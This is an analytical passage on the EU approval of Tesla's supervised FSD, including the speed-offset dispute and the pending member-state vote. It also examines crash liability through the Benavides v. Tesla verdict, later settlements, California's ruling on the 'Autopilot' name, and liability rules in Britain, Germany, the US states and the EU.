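The EU requires approval before a car goes on sale. Tesla's supervised system didn't fit UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. The company instead used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets one country provisionally approve a technology that the common rules don't allow if the maker shows that it is at least equally safe. Other countries can then recognise the approval, but the European Commission needs a vote of member states to extend it to the whole EU.

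In its Article 39 dashboard, Tesla asked for five exemptions:

| What Tesla wanted the car to do | Main evidence specific to the request |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel | Lane-change, fatigue and collision data, mostly from North America |
| Do the same on other roads | North American data, plus the European city routes |
| Start a manoeuvre even if the driver seems inattentive | Attention warnings before lane changes, and drivers' glances |
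| Corner harder than the rules allow | Hard-cornering rates, and roundabout tests |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to fit the surrounding traffic | Study 8, on speeding in Europe |

The third request is the most surprising for a supervised system. Tesla's defence rests on its finding that only 2.5% of lane changes came soon after an attention warning. That finding doesn't explain why the car should start a lane change in those cases, when it could usually wait a few seconds without any downside.

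The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla provisional approval on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of work. It carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and it checked Tesla's statistics independently. It also required Tesla to report on the system's safety every month instead of every year. RDW had the power to refuse approval, and Tesla never had to pass such a review in the United States.

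However, RDW has weakened its conclusion about the system, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in its April explanation to "at least as safe as" them by June.

RDW also says that the American and European versions are not directly comparable. This is a fair reply to critics who cite NHTSA's investigations, but it applies equally to Tesla's North American collision data. The European test data therefore matter more than the far larger American totals. InsideEVs reports that Greece's transport ministry complained about "data from the other side of the Atlantic", although it conceded that the system should reduce accidents.

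Each additional country that recognizes the Dutch approval adds only limited independent evidence, because countries can rely on the Dutch file instead of testing the system themselves. Slovenia accepted the approval without doing its own tests, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), assessed the system for Finnish conditions.

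### The dispute over speeding

American owners can choose driving modes up to one called Mad Max. European cars had two other functions (Claims Journal, 2026). *Contextual Max Speed* adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, and *Speed Offset* let the driver set a speed above the legal limit, originally by up to 50%.

Study 8 is Tesla's evidence for letting the system exceed the speed limit. Tesla took 708 random samples of European driving in which the system was above the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it, and in 99.9% of cases no faster than the fastest. If the 99.9% figure covers all 708 samples, the car was faster than every vehicle around it in only one.

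This is good evidence that the car wasn't driving much faster than the traffic around it. There is also a safety argument for matching traffic, because a much slower car forces others to brake or overtake. But Tesla chose only samples in which the car was already speeding, so the result can't show how often it speeds, and it doesn't compare crashes at the two speeds. A driver could also use Speed Offset on an empty road, where there is no traffic to match.

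The size of the offset matters a great deal in towns. Suppose a child steps out 28 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the limit, the car just stops in time. At 55 km/h, 10% over the limit, it hits the child at about 27 km/h. At 75 km/h, the old maximum, it hits the child at about 66 km/h.

Sweden objected to the speeding, and ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on EU countries to reject both functions. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was a concern there too, but that Estonia approved the system because the driver remains responsible. Tesla gives a similar defence, which is coherent for a supervised car, though it is odd to have a machine help someone break the law. An unsupervised car would need a different justification, since nobody inside would be choosing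 or watching its speed.

In October, Germany's transport ministry announced that Tesla had agreed to a new name and a 10% limit on speeding, according to Schock (2026) in *Tesla-FSD*. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW had approved the lower limit by 3 November. The speed offset now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

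### ETSC's objections and the meeting on 15 December

ETSC, the road-safety council, objects to the approval procedure as much as to the car. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (ETSC, 2026) points out that Article 40 would oblige the Commission to start bringing the underlying UN regulation into line with an approved exemption. A private committee vote on one company's product could therefore change the rules for every maker. Britain and Japan had already asked to pause work on those rules until there was more experience with existing systems.

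In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC (2026) asked who would investigate if something went wrong, because Europe has no equivalent of NHTSA or the NTSB. This is its best point, because although RDW can demand data and restrict the approval, it would be reviewing a system it approved itself. ETSC also asked for evidence that drivers don't become over-reliant during months of ordinary use. RDW's long test period may not provide that evidence, because test drivers know they are supposed to look for mistakes.

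The committee has discussed the system at two meetings without voting, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Officials moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, and the draft agenda lists the item "with possible vote". Jakobi cites a letter in which the Commission said everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but it is unclear whether those changes are enough.

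Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By late November, twelve countries with about 28.7% of the population had approved the system nationally, according to Faisal (2026), *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. France, which had threatened to oppose it, announced on 4 December that it would vote yes. If all twelve also vote yes, that makes 13 countries with about 44% of the population. Germany would bring the total to 14 countries and about 62%, and adding either Spain or Poland would then meet both thresholds.

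Jakobi writes that if the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months, so European owners could lose a feature they already use. If it passes, Tesla can offer the system in all 27 countries, but only for supervised driving. RDW states that a car with it "is not self-driving" and that the driver must always remain in control. The first two exemptions depend on the car being able to monitor the driver. To let European owners stop watching the road, Tesla would have to apply again under the rules for automated driving, with evidence about what the car does when nobody takes over.

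## Who is liable when the car drives

Even a car that has passed every review will sometimes crash. Suppose a car runs a red light and hits a cyclist who is crossing on green. She breaks her pelvis, and her medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $500,000. Three kinds of legal case can follow. The state can punish whoever committed the *traffic offence*. The cyclist can bring a *negligence claim* against a person who drove or supervised carelessly. She can also bring a *product claim* against the maker if a defect in the car helped cause the crash.

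### One crash at three levels

| | Traffic offence | Negligence claim | Product claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (Level 2) | The driver | The driver | The maker, which will blame the driver |
| Level 3 | Depends on local law | The driver, if they misused the system or ignored a request to take over | The maker |
| Level 4, private car | Depends on local law | The owner, but only for neglect such as worn tyres | The maker |

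Under supervised driving, the cyclist's easiest claim is against the driver. She must prove that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injuries, and a video of the red light provides most of the evidence she needs. The driver can't use the fact that the software was driving as a defense, because the driver was responsible for catching its mistakes.

Her product claim is harder to prove. Under Florida law, she must show that the car was already defective when it left the maker and that the defect was a substantial cause of her injuries (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025). There are two tests for a design defect. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a car is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the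 *risk-utility test*, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving that design out made the car unreasonably unsafe. She needs expert witnesses under either test.

At Level 3, the driver may have been reading email with the maker's permission. To hold the driver liable, the cyclist would have to show that the driver used the system where it wasn't meant to work or ignored a request to take over. Her claim would therefore depend largely on the car's log. A driver who kept reading after 15 seconds' warning looks careless, but one who had only two seconds does not. If the car made no request, she may have only the product claim. The case is hypothetical for now, because the Mercedes and BMW systems drive only on motorways.

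At Level 4 the owner may be asleep, so a missed traffic light is not the owner's negligence, though refusing a safety update could be. The cyclist could be worse off than at Level 2 because she no longer has a simple claim against an insured driver. To recover her $500,000, she may have to prove a defect in a neural network, and expert fees could use up much of the money.

### Benavides v. Tesla

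The most important American product liability claim so far concerns Autopilot, not FSD. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on such roads, but he was pressing the accelerator and going 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

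According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't warn McGee about them or brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car was then about 46 metres away, and a driver who braked hard at that instant would have needed about 55 metres to stop.

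Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had told police that he looked down and ran the stop sign, and he accepted that driving safely was his responsibility. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla's design had encouraged him to stop watching the road. The owner's manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on this road anyway. He had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again with Autopilot back on. He testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes.

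Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide the design and warning claims, because an injury can have more than one substantial cause. She also found that the car's on-screen messages to pay attention were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they omitted the risk that an inattentive driver might kill someone. She dismissed a claim that this particular car was badly manufactured.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. If those two sums are Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the total harm at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the total against the company to about $243 million.

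### Why a careless driver doesn't end the claim

A supervising driver takes a large share of the blame, which matters most when the driver is the one hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. The victims in Key Largo were bystanders who were not at fault. If a jury split the blame for the cyclist's injuries the same way, the maker would owe her $165,000 and she would have to get the rest from the driver.

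The claim survives because carmakers must allow for mistakes they can foresee. The *Special Verdict Form* for a California trial over the death of Tesla driver Walter Huang would have asked jurors whether his car was as safe as an ordinary consumer expects when "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way. Researchers have measured for years how drivers stop watching a system that rarely fails, so this misuse is highly foreseeable.

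Pressing the accelerator also does not automatically clear the carmaker of liability. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20%, and Autopilot kept steering. The driver in the 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, pressed it to 100%, which gives Tesla a much better defence in that case.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

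The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups support Tesla. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had faulted Tesla for leaving out three features: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that none of these was customary in 2019, and that Florida law requires a product to be judged by the knowledge of its time.

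This is a good argument about braking, because a car that reacts to objects beside its lane will brake unnecessarily more often, but it is a poor one about road restrictions and driver monitoring. McGee's car applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it could already distinguish highways from other roads. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a map that restricted where it could be used and a camera facing the driver.

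The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would bring Tesla's total down to about $170 million if the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times that share but only 1.6 times the full $129 million, so a cap based on the full amount would not reduce it.

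Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against any punitive damages, partly because the jury mainly blamed the driver. But punitive damages are for the defendant's own conduct, so the driver's larger share of the blame doesn't rule them out. At trial, the plaintiffs suggested that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, and they stressed its habit of overstating what Autopilot could do.

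Florida's legislature may change the rules before the next such case. A bill to limit liability and punitive damages for companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March, but its sponsor can bring it back (凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026)).

### Mostly settlements since then

Before Benavides, Tesla had won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit*). It settled the Huang case the day before trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit* (2024). It refused a chance to settle Benavides for $60 million, a quarter of what it may now have to pay (EVMagz).

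Since the verdict it has settled at least three more fatal cases:

- Within weeks, it settled with the family of a teenager who died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit their car from behind in Alameda County, California.
- In 2026 it settled over Johna Story, a 71-year-old whom a Tesla using FSD killed in Arizona as she directed traffic around another crash. Engadget's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* calls this the first reported death of a pedestrian involving FSD.
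- In September 2026 it settled over Genesis Mendoza, whose Model S hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph with Autopilot on. His brother was badly injured.

The terms of the settlement are secret. Settling doesn't show that the car was defective, since a company that expects to win may still pay to avoid a small chance of a huge verdict.

In the Mendoza case, the judge ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation could go ahead. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) attributes Tesla's settlement to this ruling. The ruling may have helped, but Tesla settled 16 months later, after losing the Benavides case.

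### California's ruling on the names

On 16 December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" to market its cars. The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also cites Tesla's claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had argued that the department had known about the names for years and done nothing. The judge wrote that the names followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

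The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. Instead of suspending either licence immediately, the California DMV gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing before the deadline (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD. Particle.news' *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn False-Advertising Ruling on Autopilot, FSD* reports that Tesla also dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada and began selling FSD only by subscription, at $99 a month.

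Tesla complied with the order but is suing to have it withdrawn, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*.

A feature's name matters in crash cases because it affects what an ordinary buyer expects of the car. In Benavides, the plaintiffs had evidence from Tesla's surveys that a significant number of consumers thought "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. A maker that overstates what its car can do therefore makes the car look more defective.

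Buyers whose only complaint is that they were misled have a harder time. In a separate case in California, Tesla asked the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, to break up a class action, arguing that nobody had shown that every buyer saw the disputed statement (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). In October 2026 the buyers asked the full court to let them continue as a group.

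### Who counts as the driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person who could take the controls is the *user in charge*. While an authorised system is driving, the user in charge can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, including the red light. The company behind the system faces regulatory penalties instead. The user is still responsible for things like insurance and roadworthiness, and loses the immunity if they fail to take over in time after the car signals them to. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the cyclist first and can then recover the money from the maker. This helps her a great deal, because an insurer with hundreds of such claims can afford experts that she can't. But the immunity can't apply until the government starts authorising cars.

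In Germany, the car's *keeper*, usually the owner, is liable for injuries even when not at fault, and compulsory insurance covers this. The limit for deaths and injuries rises from €5 million to €10 million per crash when an automated system was driving. A Level 3 driver must take over when the car signals them to, or when it is obvious that the system can't handle the situation. The law presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this by showing that they used the system properly. The keeper's insurer can make a claim against the manufacturer over a defect. For Level 4, a 2021 law requires approved operating areas and a *technical supervisor* who can shut the car down remotely, which few private owners could arrange alone.

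US states disagree about who counts as the driver. Florida treats the automated system as the operator. Texas chose the system's owner, which made sense for fleets but is unclear for a private car whose owner rents the software by the month. California chose the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on. These rules mainly determine who is responsible for traffic offences, and they don't settle who must compensate a cyclist the car hits.

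In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software and makes the maker liable for defects that its later updates introduce. The cyclist still has to prove a defect, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, although the maker may rebut that presumption. This rule suits a crash caused by an end-to-end network. Most Teslas already on European roads stay under the old rules, unless courts decide that a large enough update turns an old car into a new product.

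### What makers promise and insurers charge

Mercedes has said that it takes responsibility if Drive Pilot is driving and fails to work as designed. A maker is usually liable for a defective product anyway, so the promise is less generous than it sounds. It is still useful to drivers, because Mercedes is telling them in advance that it won't blame them for looking away.

In July 2025, BYD went further on a much smaller risk, promising Chinese owners that it would pay for damage their cars caused while parking themselves, without a claim on the owner's insurance. Cars park themselves at walking pace, so most claims will be for scraped paint.

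Tesla owns and runs its Robotaxis, so it can't blame a driver or customer when one of the cars runs a red light. With FSD (Supervised), Tesla's terms make the driver responsible. Tesla isn't known to have promised to pay for crashes in owners' cars once they drive unsupervised. In 2016 Musk said the owner's insurance should cover such crashes unless Tesla's design was at fault, and compared Tesla to a lift manufacturer, which isn't responsible for every lift in the world. The question of who pays is urgent because, under the plan for 2027, owners' cars in the Robotaxi fleet will carry strangers on Tesla's instructions. A contract between Tesla and an owner can't bind other people, such as a cyclist the car hits, because they didn't sign it.

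Insurers have started to price supervised driving. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile when FSD was on, starting in Arizona. The discount, which applies only to supervised driving, is close to the 48% reduction in collisions in Tesla's road-adjusted data, and Lemonade loses money if it has underestimated the risk. But it is also a young company trying to win customers, so it may be willing to lose some money.

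### The same duty of care as a human driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman propose a simpler rule for crashes like the cyclist's. The law would treat the software as a driver that owes other road users the same duty of care as a person does, and the maker would pay when the software breaches that duty. The cyclist would have to prove only that the car ran the light and that a careful human would have stopped. She wouldn't need to find the flaw in the network or propose a better design.

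They would also give a driver who has been allowed to look away at least ten seconds after a takeover request before liability could shift from the maker, and longer if the situation required it. This would stop a maker from escaping liability by handing over control just before a crash.

Under this rule, a good average record is no defence. A maker that showed its car runs 90% fewer red lights than people do would still have to pay the cyclist. This seems right, since a taxi driver with 30 clean years also has to pay if he runs a red light and causes harm.

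The main objection is that broad liability would delay safer cars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls large verdicts for human error an "innovation tax" and warns that companies will leave out useful features to avoid them. Its brief, however, is about whether a manufacturer must add safety features to a car that a person is driving. Widen and Koopman's rule only makes the manufacturer pay for what a human driver would have paid for when the software is driving, and it requires no particular feature.

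A stronger version of the objection is that a carmaker may have to pay more per crash than a driver would. Most drivers carry limited insurance, and victims rarely collect more than the policy covers, but a large company can pay whatever a jury awards. If the average payment were ten times as high, a car that caused 80% fewer crashes would still cost twice as much in damages as the drivers it replaced. Some makers would then hold back a car that would have saved lives. Capping punitive damages for makers that disclose their crash data would reduce this problem while still compensating victims.

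### Liability as a bet on the crash rate

A manufacturer knows more about its software than outsiders do, so its willingness to pay for crashes is evidence of how safe it thinks the car is. Suppose human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles, each crash costs $150,000, and an owner's car drives itself unsupervised for 13,000 miles a year.

| Injury crashes the car causes, compared with human drivers | Cost to the maker per car per year |
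|---|---|
| Three times as many | $5,850 |
| The same | $1,950 |
| Half as many | $975 |
| 80% fewer | $390 |

A subscription at $99 a month brings in $1,188 a year. At that price, a maker that paid for every crash would lose money unless its car caused at least 39% fewer crashes than people do. Tesla claims nine times fewer major collisions. If that also held for injury crashes with no human driver, accepting liability would cost Tesla only about $220 per car each year. The subscription would easily cover that, so refusing liability would suggest that Tesla doesn't expect the figure to hold or fears what juries might award.

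A company's promise to accept liability can also mislead people about how safe its cars are. The company may accept losses to gain customers, and one close to bankruptcy can promise anything because it won't be there to pay. A large verdict may not change a rich company's behaviour either. If all 1.74 million FSD subscriptions cost $99 a month, Tesla would earn back the Benavides judgment in about six weeks.

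Courts are also slow. The Key Largo crash happened in 2019, the verdict came six years later, and the appeal was still open in the summer of 2026. By then Tesla had replaced the software and dropped the product's name. Confidential settlements keep most of the remaining information from the public, including how much Tesla thought the cases were worth.

A liability promise is most useful as evidence of safety when it covers everyone the car injures, on every road where the system can be switched on, and when the maker has set aside money to pay claims and publishes what it pays out. Neither Mercedes's promise nor BYD's comes close to meeting these conditions.
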